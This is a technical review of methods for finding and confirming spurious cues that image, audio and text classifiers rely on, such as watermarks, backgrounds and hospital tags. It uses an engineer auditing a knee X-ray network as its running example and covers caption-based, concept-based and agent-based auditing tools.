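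A test on data without counterexamples gives more direct evidence. Păduraru and colleagues removed all waterbirds on land and landbirds on water from the training data. They trained a classifier with a penalty that kept the weights of both classes equally close to each phrase BEE had found. Worst-group accuracy rose from 43.2% to 57.9%, compared with 46.6% when the penalty used random phrases unrelated to the classes. On CelebA, the same procedure raised worst-group accuracy only from 9.6% to 10.4%.

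The engineer's network isn't built on CLIP, so she can't compare its weights with phrases directly. She could instead train a BEE layer on the same X-rays and treat the phrases it finds as possible cues for her own network. There is some evidence that such cues can carry over, since a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without CLIP got only 30.1% of the pictures of peafowl with firemen right. But a later version of the same network got 80.1% right, so a cue found with one classifier may matter much less to another.

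### Sentences from the classifier's features

TExplain, by Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2023), trains a small network to translate a classifier's activations into the input of a language model. The network learns from 14 million captioned images, while the classifier and the language model stay fixed. To explain an image, TExplain generates 1,000 sentences from its activations and finds the most frequent words. The method doesn't require examples of the classifier's mistakes or a list of phrases.

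For the "fish" class of ImageNet-9, "water" was more frequent than "fish". "Man" was also common, probably because many of the pictures show anglers with their catch. On the Waterbirds training images, "water" was more prominent than "bird" for waterbirds.

These words show what the activations contain, which may be more than the final layer uses. TExplain doesn't use the final layer's weights, so "water" could appear often even if the classifier's output doesn't depend on water.

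Taghanaki and colleagues tried to use the words to repair the classifier, but their results leave open whether the words helped. They selected training images whose most frequent word wasn't "bird", masked the region that matched the most frequent word, and trained the classifier further on the masked images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 89.8% to 95.6%. However, the results of ordinary training varied by ±8.1 points between runs, and an existing masking method that uses no words reached 95.2%.

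The translator also learns its vocabulary from captions. If people seldom mention watermarks in captions, the translator gets little training in turning the activations for a watermark into words. The same weakness affects one of the paper's checks, which compares TExplain's words with those of an ordinary captioner and treats agreement as a sign of faithfulness. The two could agree because both leave out the same things.

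### Descriptions of what a class has come to mean

*Say My Name* (Ciranni, Molinaro and colleagues, 2024) still uses the network's mistakes, but can take them from the training set. The method stops training when the network is most confident in its wrong answers. On Waterbirds, this was the sixth of ten passes through the images. By the tenth, the network had begun to fit the images that don't follow the cue, and they no longer stood out as clearly.

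For the class "waterbird", the method takes images that the network classified as waterbirds, both correctly and incorrectly. It keeps ten representative images from the correct group, and a large VLM describes the selected images. The misclassified landbirds are a different kind of bird from the real waterbirds, but both groups are pictured with water, so anything that appears in the descriptions of both groups is a candidate for the cue.

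A text encoder turns each description into a list of numbers. If r(c) is the average for the correct images of class c and m(c) the average for the images wrongly assigned to it, the class is represented by

E(c) = ½ (r(c) + m(c)).

The method then subtracts the average of E over all classes, which removes content common to the whole data set, such as "bird". Finally, it ranks the recurring words by their similarity to the result.

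For waterbirds, the top words were "sea" (0.55) and "ocean" (0.54), and for landbirds they were "tree" (0.37) and "forest" (0.36). Unlike B2T's "bamboo", these words name the cue itself. But with only two classes, the subtraction gives each word equal and opposite scores for the two classes, so the ranking can't show whether the network responds to the sea or to a lack of trees.

The method also needs exceptions in the training data. Waterbirds has 240, but a data set would have none if every arthritis X-ray had the tag and no other X-ray did. BEE is the better choice for such a data set, provided that the captions mention the tag.

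In another case, a network often confused nails with mushrooms, but the words for "nail" did not show why. They included "metal" and "rusted", which are ordinary properties of nails. Ciranni and colleagues had to look at the pictures to see the likely cause, that both objects have a thin body and a bulge on top.

### Coloured patches on skin images

Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, train the model that writes the descriptions. A VLM produces 16 descriptions of each image, and CLIP scores them by how well they fit that image compared with others. If t is CLIP's representation of a description, v that of its own image, and v′ runs over all the images in the batch, the score is

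R = log [ exp(t·v/τ) / Σ exp(t·v′/τ) ],

where the constant τ controls how sharply the score separates good matches from poor ones. The VLM then trains on pairs of descriptions of the same image and learns to prefer the one with the higher score. This requires no class names or labels. Xiang and colleagues trained the model on 1,300 nature photographs and then used it on medical images without changing it.

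Their medical test used 29,967 photographs of skin lesions, some of which show coloured patches, a known spurious cue for benign lesions. Although nobody had given the model the names of any artefacts, it produced phrases that would show an auditor what to look for, such as "green circular patch", "orange circular marker" and "round sticker-like texture".

The researchers then used the phrases to filter the training data. This step did use information about the patches, because they chose the ten groups of phrases that best picked out images labeled as coming from a collection of benign lesions photographed with patches. The filter removed 6,463 training images, of which 95.5% were affected, and found 83.4% of all affected images. These figures imply that about 1,200 affected images remained.

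To measure the effect, they added a patch to images of malignant lesions that the classifier had recognised correctly. The patch made the classifier miss 74.9% of them before filtering and 59.9% after retraining on the filtered images. This is a clear improvement, but the classifier still misses most of these lesions when a patch is present, so it isn't safe to use. Affected images that remained after filtering may partly explain the misses.

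Both classifiers used the same specially trained VLM and the same phrases, so comparing them doesn't show whether the special training was necessary. An ordinary VLM might also have mentioned a bright green disc on someone's skin.

The training score favours details that set one image apart from the rest, so it works for a patch that appears in some of the pictures but not for a cue that appears in all of them. A description that fits all 1,300 images of a batch equally well scores log(1/1300), or about −7.2, however accurate it is. If every image came from the same noisy scanner, describing the noise would not raise the score.

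### The same recipe for sound

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, apply a similar method to sound. They silence random parts of a recording to find which moments matter most to the classifier's answer, and keep only the top 10%. Six audio-language models then caption these moments, rather than the classifier's mistakes. For each captioner, a language model condenses the descriptions of 30 recordings into five concepts. A concept counts only if at least three of the six captioners produced it.

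The researchers chose recordings in which each target sound occurred with another sound, such as applause with laughter. They counted a classifier as having learned to rely on the second sound if it did significantly worse on recordings without it, which happened in four of five cases.

| Target sound | Accompanying sound | Shortcut learned | Concept returned for the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | Yes | "Laughter" (5 of 6 captioners) |
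| Car | Male speech | Yes | "Male speech" (5 of 6) |
| Liquid | Female speech | Yes | "Speaking" (4 of 6) |
| Bird | Wind | Yes | "Continuous sound" (3 of 6) |
| Dog | Clock | No | None |

The method also did not name a clock as a cue for the dog classifier, which hadn't learned that shortcut. Five cases are few, but they include a control, which most of the studies on images lack.

"Wind" was a correct name, but it failed the vote because only one of the six captioners, Audio Flamingo Next, produced it. The vote is meant to remove invented sounds, and the captioners do invent some. They described a small dog's yelp as "sneezing", and enough of them described applause as an "explosion" for that concept to pass. But requiring agreement also removes correct names that only the best captioner produces. An auditor could keep the rejected concepts on a second list and test them later.

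"Continuous sound" would still help someone who went back and listened to the recordings, but a reader who saw only the list of concepts would probably not think of wind.

### Associations in image search

CLIP and similar models also rank images for a search, a task with no right answers to compare against. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) developed *SPELUNKA* for this task. It captions a whole collection of images, extracts the objects and descriptions mentioned, and merges words with the same meaning. It then calculates each term's shift, which is how much more often the term appears in captions of the top-ranked images than in captions of the whole collection. If 30% of all captions mention a smile but 42% of those for the top-ranked images do, the shift for "smiling" is 12 percentage points.

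For the query "person" in a collection of faces, one model's top results contained more Asian women (18.7 points), Asian men (16.9 points) and smiling people (12.3 points) than the collection as a whole. Parent and colleagues repeated the search on a second collection to see whether these shifts came from the models or from the photographs. Of the 15 shifts they could compare across several models, 14 went in the same direction in both collections, though some were much smaller in the second.

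Captioners have biases too, and the paper addresses this with a short derivation. Let α be the share of images with a feature whose captions mention it, and β the share of images without the feature whose captions mention it anyway. On average,

observed shift = (α − β) × true shift.

As long as α is larger than β, the observed shift has the right direction, even if the captioner often overlooks the feature.

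A captioner that misses features can make the shift look smaller than it is. If it mentions a feature in only 20% of the images that have it and never in images that lack it, a true shift of 20 points appears as 4, which is below the 5-point minimum that Parent and colleagues use for most of their results. If the captioner never mentions the feature, α and β are both 0, so the observed shift is 0 whatever the true shift is.

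The derivation also assumes that α and β are the same for the top images as for the rest, and B2T's results give a reason to doubt this. Its highest-scoring single keyword for misclassified landbirds was "seagull" (3.10), although gulls belong to the waterbird class. The captioning model probably produced "seagull" because the bird was over water, the same cue that misled the classifier.

Suppose, for example, that no picture contains a seagull, but a captioner adds one to 30% of the captions for seaside pictures. If 60% of the top images but only 30% of the collection show the seaside, "seagull" appears in 18% of the top captions and 9% of all captions. The method would then report a shift of 9 percentage points for "seagull".

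### What captions leave out

None of these studies measures how often captioners omit a visible watermark, background or blur. The closest evidence on backgrounds is a comparison by Kim, Mo and colleagues, who ran B2T with five captioners.

| Class | Keyword | Captioners that led to it |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | forest | 5 of 5 |
| | bamboo | 5 of 5 |
| | woods | 2 of 5 |
| | rainforest | 1 of 5 |
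| Landbird | beach | 5 of 5 |
| | boat | 4 of 5 |
| | ocean | 3 of 5 |
| | lake | 1 of 5 |

Every captioner led to at least one good name for each background, so it hardly matters that some missed "woods". A background fills much of the picture, and people usually mention it when they describe a scene. A small mark fills little of the picture, and people don't usually mention it. If a captioner misses one word for the mark, there may be no other word to use instead.

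Filters for rare words make this worse. *Say My Name* keeps only words that appear in at least 15% of a class's captions. About a fifth of the horse pictures in Pascal VOC had a copyright tag, so in a representative sample, a captioner would have to mention the tag in about three out of four pictures that show it for the word to pass the filter. When Ciranni and colleagues switched the filter off in one test on Waterbirds, "watermark" appeared among the words for waterbirds with a score of 0.23. It disappeared when they required a word to be in 10% of the captions. Even that score may be due to spelling, since the text encoder could have responded to the "water" in "watermark".

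Blur has a further disadvantage, because researchers often treat remarks about photographic quality as a fault. Xiang and colleagues count "photographic filler" among the uninformative phrases that their training suppresses. The people who compared the descriptions were also told to treat any information about the background as low quality. These standards make sense for describing a bird, but an auditor may need the phrases they remove.

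Better captioners should help with small marks. An auditor can also ask a VLM directly about text, borders, stickers and sharpness, but that again means starting from a list of suspected cues, although a broad one. According to the B2T paper, cues in specialised images, such as medical and satellite pictures, are likely to cause trouble because captioners learn mostly from the web. Păduraru and colleagues add that CLIP's representation may lose some fine detail. In that case, a correct caption wouldn't be enough, because CLIP couldn't match the word to the images.

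The engineer can measure part of this problem by pasting a tag onto 50 X-rays, running the captioner on them and counting how many captions mention the tag. If none does, the true rate is probably below 6%, since a captioner that mentioned tags 6% of the time would miss all 50 only about 5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰). In that case, the absence of "tag" from a list of keywords would be almost no evidence that her network ignores tags. She can test only marks that she can think of and add, but the results give her some idea of how the captioner would handle others of the same size.

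## Refining an explanation that is incomplete

Suppose the engineer has found and named the tag, so her explanation now reads "narrow joint space, bone spurs, hospital tag". She still doesn't know whether the network uses anything else. She can measure how much of the network's behaviour these words leave unexplained and add more, or she can have a language model propose, test and revise an explanation.

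### Measuring what a list of concepts leaves out

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a completeness score. They replace the activations at one layer with concept scores, which record how well each part of the image matches each concept vector. A small network learns to turn these scores back into activations, and the classifier's own later layers then predict the class. The completeness score compares the resulting accuracy with the classifier's usual accuracy:

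completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (usual accuracy − chance).

If a two-class classifier is normally 90% accurate and the concepts alone allow 80% accuracy, completeness is (80 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.75.

A low score doesn't mean that the listed concepts are useless. Take a classifier that answers "yes" if an odd number of independent cues is present. Someone who knows all the cues but one can still only guess, so completeness stays at 0 until the last cue joins the list and raises it to 1. To divide the credit, Yeh and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory. The importance of concept i among m concepts is

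s_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ η(S with i) − η(S) ],

where η is completeness and S runs over all sets of the other concepts. This is the average rise in completeness when i joins the list, over every possible order of adding the concepts. In the odd-number example, each cue gets 1/m. TCAV might miss all of them, because it assumes that a concept pushes the score in a consistent direction.

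The researchers also search for concepts that maximize completeness. They tested this on computer-generated images with up to 15 shapes each, of which only five affected the labels. People who looked at example patches for the concepts identified all five shapes, compared with three for ACE's concepts.

Training the small network can take a long time, but *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) derives a simple formula for one yes-or-no concept c and a classifier with two answers, coded as +1 and −1. The share of answers that the concept recovers is

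½ + ½ Σ |average answer when c = ℓ| × P(c = ℓ),

summed over the two values ℓ of the concept.

The invented carton classifier, whose score was 1 for box edges plus 3 for the watermark, shows what this can miss. Suppose it answers "carton" only when the score is above 2, so that only the watermark matters. Of the 50 images with visible edges, 40 have the watermark, so the average answer is (40 − 10) / 50 = 0.6, and for the other 50 images it is −0.6. "Box edges" recovers ½ + ½ × 0.6 = 80% of the answers, even though the edges never change an answer. Measured against the classifier's own answers, completeness is (80 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.6.

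That is low enough to prompt a search for another cue. But like the residual in the earlier regression, completeness does not reveal a missing cue if the two cues always occur together. It may also fall only slightly if the missing cue is rare. If leaving that cue out lowered accuracy from 90% to 88%, completeness would still be 0.95.

### Adding a part without names

A residual can also be part of the model. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn an existing network into a concept bottleneck model. They keep its encoder, score each image along a set of concept vectors, and fit a weighted sum g of these scores to the class labels. They then freeze g and add a residual part r, which receives the full activations a:

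class scores = g(concept scores) + r(a).

Because r can only correct what g leaves over, an auditor can switch it off to see how much the model loses.

| Data | Measure | Original network | Concepts only | Concepts and residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, everyday objects | Accuracy | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| CUB, birds | Accuracy | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000, skin lesions | AUROC | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
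| ISIC, skin lesions | AUROC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

On CIFAR-100, the 170 concepts clearly lack something. Yuksekgonul and colleagues think the concepts are too coarse to separate similar classes, which would be a harmless gap. An auditor can't tell from the residual alone whether this is the reason or the concepts omit a cue such as a watermark. But in the researchers' analysis, the residual changed answers that the concepts had got wrong and barely changed confident ones, so the images it corrected are the ones to inspect. They warn that the residual may dominate when the concepts are insufficient.

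On HAM10000, eight medical signs are enough to nearly match the original network. This doesn't prove that the network uses only those signs, because concept scores can carry information that their names don't suggest. For example, Schmalwasser and colleagues learned concept vectors for their synthetic shapes from very different pictures, such as abstract patterns. The final layer still got 100% of the classes right, while the correct rule for turning concepts into classes got only 21%. A residual part would have had nothing to correct, even though the concepts no longer matched their names.

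Using more concepts can hide the fact that an explanation is incomplete. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 527 concepts taken from text for CIFAR-100, accuracy without the residual rose from 0.520 to 0.600. This gain may not mean that the new concepts named what was missing, because adding random concepts also raises accuracy. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that named concepts did only marginally better than random ones on the same data.

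The residual part also learns from the true labels, not from the original network's answers. If the engineer fitted it on X-rays in which tags and arthritis were unrelated, the tag would not help predict the labels, and the residual would not use it even if her network did. For an audit, she should fit both parts to her network's own scores.

The order of training also matters. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes a version that feeds the concept scores and the activations into the final layer side by side. This version keeps the original performance but is less faithful, because the final layer can bypass the concepts.

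### Turning the residual into words

Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to name what the residual contains. Their model uses CLIP's representation f of the image and begins with a base list of concepts W. It adds a few vectors U that have no names:

class scores = Ψ_c(W·f) + Ψ_r(U·f),

where Ψ_c and Ψ_r are weighted sums. For each batch of images, training first improves the named part alone, then freezes it and adjusts the unnamed vectors to reduce the remaining error.

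The method then replaces the unnamed vectors one at a time. It removes one, adds a new vector to the named part, and trains this vector to reduce

classification error + 0.1 × (1 − average similarity to the five closest candidate words).

The second term pulls the vector towards words in a large list of candidate nouns and adjectives taken from descriptions of photographs. If the term's weight is too low, the vector resembles no word. If the weight is too high, the vector settles on a nearby word that doesn't help with the classification.

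| Images | Base concepts | After adding concepts | CLIP without concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 79.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| Fruit | 43.6% | 66.2% | 73.9% |
| CUB, birds | 59.9% | 62.4% | 72.1% |

The new concepts closed most of the gap for animals and fruit but little of it for birds. Shang and colleagues suggest that common words can't express the small differences between species and that such data need a specialised list. The unexplained ten points are a useful warning that the explanation is incomplete.

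Two of the new concepts were "rough", which separated hawthorns from peaches, and "nectar", which separated honeybees from dragonflies. The paper explains that honeybees gather nectar from flowers. But nectar is hardly visible in most photographs, so the concept probably responds to the flower, which would make it a background cue with a name that seems to describe bees. CLIP is known to mistake ants for bees when a flower is in the picture. The researchers didn't test their method on planted cues, so they didn't measure how often it finds such cues or names them correctly.

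A name can come only from the candidate list, so a vector for scanner noise would get whichever listed word fits it best. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts concepts from the network's representation and then has a multimodal language model describe them. The names therefore don't depend on a list made in advance, though they still depend on what that model detects in the images.

### UNBOX

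A language model can also refine an explanation by experiment. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) does this for classifiers that an auditor can reach only through an online service that returns class probabilities. It works in rounds of five steps each.

1. An image generator draws a picture from a short prompt.
2. The classifier returns its score for the class under study.
3. A program compares the score with a running average of earlier scores and with a target. It turns the result into stock sentences, for instance that confidence has improved but is still very low, so the prompt needs strong changes.
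4. A language model reads these sentences and writes feedback on the prompt.
5. Another language model applies the feedback and writes a new prompt of at most 20 words.

UNBOX also records its best prompts. It generates a separate picture for each important word in them and stores the five highest-scoring words, so that it doesn't lose a useful idea when it changes the prompt. The search ends when the classifier assigns ten pictures in a row to the class, or after 1,000 rounds.

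For ImageNet classes, the search starts from "a picture of a random object". For Waterbirds, Carnemolla and colleagues started it from "a picture of a bird", reasoning that an auditor usually knows what a classifier is for. They also added a captioner, LLaVA, because a search for the best overall prompt can average out spurious cues. LLaVA listed five visual details for every high-scoring picture, and the most frequent details became the explanation. These details included "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds.

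To check these words, the team used CLIP to sort the training images into groups, as B2T does, and retrained the classifier with a group-robust method. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Source of the groups | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary training | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| UNBOX | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| DEXTER | 90.5% | 91.3% |
| B2T | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| LADDER | 92.4% | 89.2% |
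| True group labels | 89.9% | 90.0% |

UNBOX performs nearly as well as methods that have far more access, but its search for words is the only step that works without data, since the retraining uses the full training set. Its words describe the backgrounds well enough to sort the images. The results are weaker evidence that it can find an unknown cue, because almost any sensible words for water and forest would produce similar groups.

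The examples from ImageNet are closer to a real audit. Water, waves and sea animals often triggered a ResNet-50's "snorkel" class without a snorkel, and scenes of typing triggered a vision transformer's "space bar" class whether or not the key was visible. The main numerical test, which measures how well the descriptions identify the right class among 30, is harder to interpret. UNBOX scored 0.64 on the ResNet-50 and 0.49 on the transformer, compared with 0.03 for guessing. Carnemolla and colleagues point out that a low score may reflect a real shortcut, since an accurate description of a biased class would not match its name. But a failed search would also give a low score.

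The search clearly failed on the class "howler monkey". Many ImageNet pictures of this class show dense leaves with subtle textures that are hard to put into words, so changing the prompt barely affected the score and the search did not converge. Scanner noise would probably cause the same problem.

### DEXTER and GIFT

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method from an overlapping team, needs the classifier's weights but no images. It starts from a sentence with blanks, which the language model BERT fills in. An image generator turns the completed sentence into a picture, and the classifier scores it. DEXTER uses the weights to calculate how to adjust BERT's choice of words to raise the score, so it doesn't have to rely on written feedback.

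DEXTER tested its prompts on 30 ImageNet classes by generating 100 pictures for each. For 15 classes with known spurious features, the classifier recognised an average of 63 pictures, compared with 43 when the prompt gave only the class name. For the other 15, the figures were 88 and 86. One would expect this pattern if DEXTER's prompts contained spurious cues that the class names don't suggest, but the results varied widely between classes.

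DEXTER also captions 50 such pictures and has a language model write a report on the classifier's biases. To test the reports, the team trained two classifiers to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties. One was trained on data in which men were overrepresented among the young and women among the old, and the other on balanced data. People then rated the reports on a scale of 1 to 5. The reports on the biased classifier averaged 4.2 for one class and 4.1 for the other, and those on the balanced classifier averaged 3.9 for both. An auditor would need to know how often a report on the balanced classifier described a bias that wasn't there, which the ratings don't show.

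GIFT, from 2024, also describes whole classes in words. In their UNBOX paper, Carnemolla and colleagues group it with DEXTER as a method that needs access to a classifier's internals.

### An agent that checks its own conclusion

MAIA, also from 2024, gives a language model tools for running experiments on a vision model. The agent forms hypotheses, tests them and reports a conclusion. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) adds a check on that conclusion. Its agent, SAIA, runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and works in a loop.

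1. It looks at the real images that score highest for a class and proposes attributes that might explain the scores.
2. It writes code to generate or edit images, such as a suit in several colours, and obtains their scores.
3. It revises its hypotheses and runs more experiments until it reaches a conclusion.
4. A separate language model writes ten prompts that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. All 20 include the object itself.
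5. If the average scores of the two sets are too close, SAIA studies the pictures and starts again.

In one run, SAIA concluded that a classifier preferred teddy bears in educational settings. It revised this hypothesis after the check showed that pictures of a child playing with the bear scored highest. Most runs ended after two to four rounds.

To measure this, the team built 130 models with planted reliance on 18 kinds of attribute, including colour, material, setting, and the age or gender of a person. In each model, one existing program detects the object, such as a bird, and another checks for the attribute, such as a beach. A rule lowers the score if the attribute is missing. Some models have unusual biases, such as an apron detector that gives higher scores to aprons on men.

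The main measure is the share of 20 new images for which a conclusion correctly predicts a high or low score. This share rose with more rounds of reflection and approached the result for the true descriptions. SAIA also did better than the best of ten separate MAIA-style runs, so the gain doesn't come only from making more attempts. But the measure closely resembles the check SAIA uses to decide when to stop, which gives SAIA an advantage. GPT-4 also judged which descriptions were closer in meaning to the truth. When the planted reliance was strong, it preferred SAIA's descriptions to those of the three other methods in 59% to 62% of comparisons, modestly above the 50% expected if there were no difference.

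The benchmark is also easier than a real audit in that most of its cues have a short name by design, because the program that checks for them works from a text description. None of the 130 models relies on a watermark or scanner noise.

### Plausible answers that pass the check

Ten more models each relied on two attributes. Five required both attributes, such as a bench being wooden and on a beach, and either attribute was enough for the other five.

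| Planted reliance | Agent | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes needed | SAIA | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| | MAIA | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Either attribute enough | SAIA | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| | MAIA | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Li and colleagues think that SAIA does badly on the either-or models because it stops once it has found one attribute. Its check can allow this. Suppose SAIA concludes that a detector responds to wooden benches. If the detector needs both wood and a beach, most pictures of wooden benches score low, so the check fails and SAIA keeps investigating. If either is enough, all the wooden benches score high and the metal ones score low unless one happens to be on a beach, so the conclusion passes even though it leaves out the beach.

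The engineer's network could be like this, answering "arthritis" for either a narrow joint or a tag. The explanation "narrow joint space" would then pass the check as long as none of the low-scoring X-rays had a tag. Measuring the residual on real X-rays would help reveal the omission, because a healthy knee with a tag would score much higher than the explanation predicts.

### Images that don't show what the test needs

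These methods also depend on what an image generator can draw. When Li and colleagues made the generator ignore half of SAIA's prompts, the agent detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials and changed its approach or disregarded the pictures. That is encouraging, but a generated X-ray with slightly wrong sensor noise would be harder to spot than an unrelated picture.

Image generators also have their own associations, and the one in this study almost always drew a man when asked for "a person wearing a tie". If a tie detector relies on the presence of a man, such pictures all score high and the agent has nothing to compare. SAIA still found the reliance when the team varied the share of men in the generated pictures from 0% to 100%, but it needed more rounds when most of them showed men. It also did worse on models with unusual preferences, probably because its language model has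 associations similar to the generator's.

The size of an effect can differ between generated and real images. SAIA reported that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. It also reported that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and on viewing angle to detect bikers. The team then chose real photographs with and without each attribute.

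| Model and target | Generated, with / without | Real, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |

The differences all go in the same direction in both kinds of image, which supports the findings. But the effect of the classroom shrinks by more than half, while the effect of the viewing angle grows fivefold. The real photographs may also differ in other ways, because the team selected them rather than editing them.

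For X-rays, the engineer could replace the generator with a function that pastes tags and other suspected marks onto real images.

Time and money are smaller obstacles. A SAIA run of ten rounds costs about $3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes. DEXTER takes about 10 minutes per class to find its words. UNBOX takes about 15 seconds per round on two H100 graphics processors, so a class that uses all 1,000 rounds takes just over four hours. That is practical for a knee network with five grades of arthritis, but someone auditing an ImageNet classifier would probably have to choose which of the 1,000 classes to examine.

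## Confirming that the classifier relies on the cue, and repairing it

The engineer's search suggests that her network relies on the hospital tag, but she has not yet confirmed this. The tag might be common in the arthritis X-rays, and even represented in the network's activations, without affecting any diagnosis.

### Correlated, decodable and used

A cue is decodable if a simple classifier can work it out from the network's activations. Use, by contrast, is another word for reliance, and *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) writes it as a formula. A classifier f uses a cue M if there are two values m₁ and m₂ for which

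P( f(x) | do(M = m₁) ) ≠ P( f(x) | do(M = m₂) ),

where "do" means that someone sets the cue instead of waiting for images in which it happens to differ. Decodability doesn't imply use. Suppose an encoder produces one number for the width of the joint and another for the tag, and the final layer gives the second number a weight of 0. Anyone could read the tag from the activations, yet adding or removing it would never change the diagnosis.

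The same gap appears in the human visual system, where researchers can decode an object's category from many parts, but only some of these signals predict how people categorise the object (*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, 2026).

In *Representation Is Not Reliance*, Gröbner, Arnold and Clement (2026) extracted shortcut concepts from an image classifier trained on biased data, then looked for the same concepts in a model trained without the bias. The concepts were still there, clearly separable and in coherent regions of the image, and they predicted the class again once the test data had the same correlation as the biased data. Searching the second model's activations could therefore have turned up a shortcut that it had never learned.

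A strong correlation between a cue and a label in the training data doesn't prove that the classifier uses the cue either. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested this on text classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present. A language model proposed such surface patterns and wrote each one as a short program that could run on every example. Ten patterns passed statistical tests on two separate parts of the data. Another language model then rewrote sentences to remove a pattern but keep the meaning, and the researchers measured how the classifiers' probabilities changed.

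BERT, an older language model, used nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, trained on the same data, used six. One pattern had an odds ratio of 10.01, but neither model used it. On two collections of film reviews, the method found that BERT used none of the 13 patterns it could test. The researchers expected this because the patterns were words that express the sentiment itself. The result is still useful because it shows that the method does not always find reliance.

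### Testing many concepts together

Linear probes and concept vectors test each concept separately, so a cue the network doesn't use can score high because it is correlated with something the network does use. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) tests all the concepts at once. The method needs a few hundred images labelled for the class and for every suspected concept.

1. Record the activations at one layer for all the images.
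2. Find the weighted mix of concepts and the direction in the activations that vary together most strongly. Subtract both and repeat until a new pair adds almost nothing.
3. For each mix, divide the explained variance among the concepts. The one with the largest weight gets everything it can explain, the next gets only what it adds, and so on. The class label takes part as if it were another concept.
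4. Report each concept's share of the layer's variance, and the share that none of them explains.

In an invented example, the class label explains 50% of the variance in a layer. The tag explains 30% when tested separately, but adds only 2% once the label is included. ICON therefore attributes 2% to the tag and leaves 48% unexplained.

The researchers tested this on skin images by adding a mark that looks like the edge of a microscope lens. They audited a network trained without the mark on images in which the mark's correlation with melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. In the last two layers, ICON gave the mark less than 1% of the total score for all concepts at every correlation, while the mark's share under a linear probe rose with the correlation, to as much as 12%. In networks trained to rely on the mark, its share at the output rose to 43%. The early layers of both kinds of network represented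 the mark, but only the networks that relied on it still represented it at the output.

In a study of brain scans, a network distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, and ICON attributed its output mainly to sex. A linear probe also ranked sex highly, but it ranked several health measures highly too, so the probe couldn't establish whether the network was using a real sign of drinking. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to chance.

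The rule that removes false alarms can also hide a real cue. If nearly every arthritis X-ray in the engineer's audit set has a tag, ICON could attribute the tag's effect to the label "arthritis". Rane and colleagues audited the networks that relied on the microscope mark using images in which only 10% of melanomas had the mark, so that experiment didn't test a case like hers. She should collect an audit set in which tags and arthritis are only weakly related. ICON also assumes that the network represents concepts linearly, and it can't identify a concept that nobody supplied. Because ICON's evidence is only observational, Rane and colleagues recommend checking its results with targeted tests.

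### Comparing groups of images

The weakest test of reliance compares existing images with and without the cue. The comparison is reliable only if the two groups are alike in every other way. If tagged X-rays come from a hospital with sicker patients, the network could diagnose arthritis more often in those X-rays without using the tag.

Ravuru and Srivastava look only at examples in which the cue is present but suggests the wrong answer. For the engineer, these are healthy knees with a tag. If the network classifies 40% of them as arthritic but only 10% of healthy knees without a tag, she has a good reason to keep investigating the tag. She could also match the groups by age, sex and machine, but she can't match them for differences she doesn't know about.

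### Adding or removing the cue

When a cue can be pasted or erased exactly, changing it in the image is the strongest test, because the same image serves as its own comparison. The spurious score works this way. The test still needs a control, because any mark also covers part of the picture and adds edges, which could change the classifier's answer regardless of the cue.

In this invented example, an auditor adds the carton watermark to 200 images of other objects, and the classifier's answer changes for 30 of them, or 15%. She then adds a control mark of the same size, position and contrast to the same 200 images, and 12 answers change, or 6%. She can therefore attribute only 9 of the 15 percentage points to the watermark.

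To check whether the difference could be chance, she needs the number of images that changed under only one of the marks. If no image changed under both, the statistic used earlier for paired questions is

χ² = (30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 7.7.

If all 12 images that changed under the control mark also changed under the watermark, the test statistic is 18² / 18 = 18. Both values are above 3.84, so the difference is significant at the 5% level regardless of the overlap.

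She should also look at the new answers. If 24 of the 30 became "carton", compared with 1 of the 12, the watermark is making the classifier more likely to choose that class. If the new answers are spread across many classes, the watermark may only be hiding the objects.

A plain grey pattern would be a better control than a mark with letters. Even an English word lowered ResNet-50's accuracy in the ImageNet-W tests, so a mark with letters would contain part of the cue, and subtracting its effect would understate how much the classifier relies on the cue. Alavi (2026) similarly argues in *Peel, Don't Whack* that the control for a new background should be another background of the same type, because any large edit can move the scores of images chosen for being extreme.

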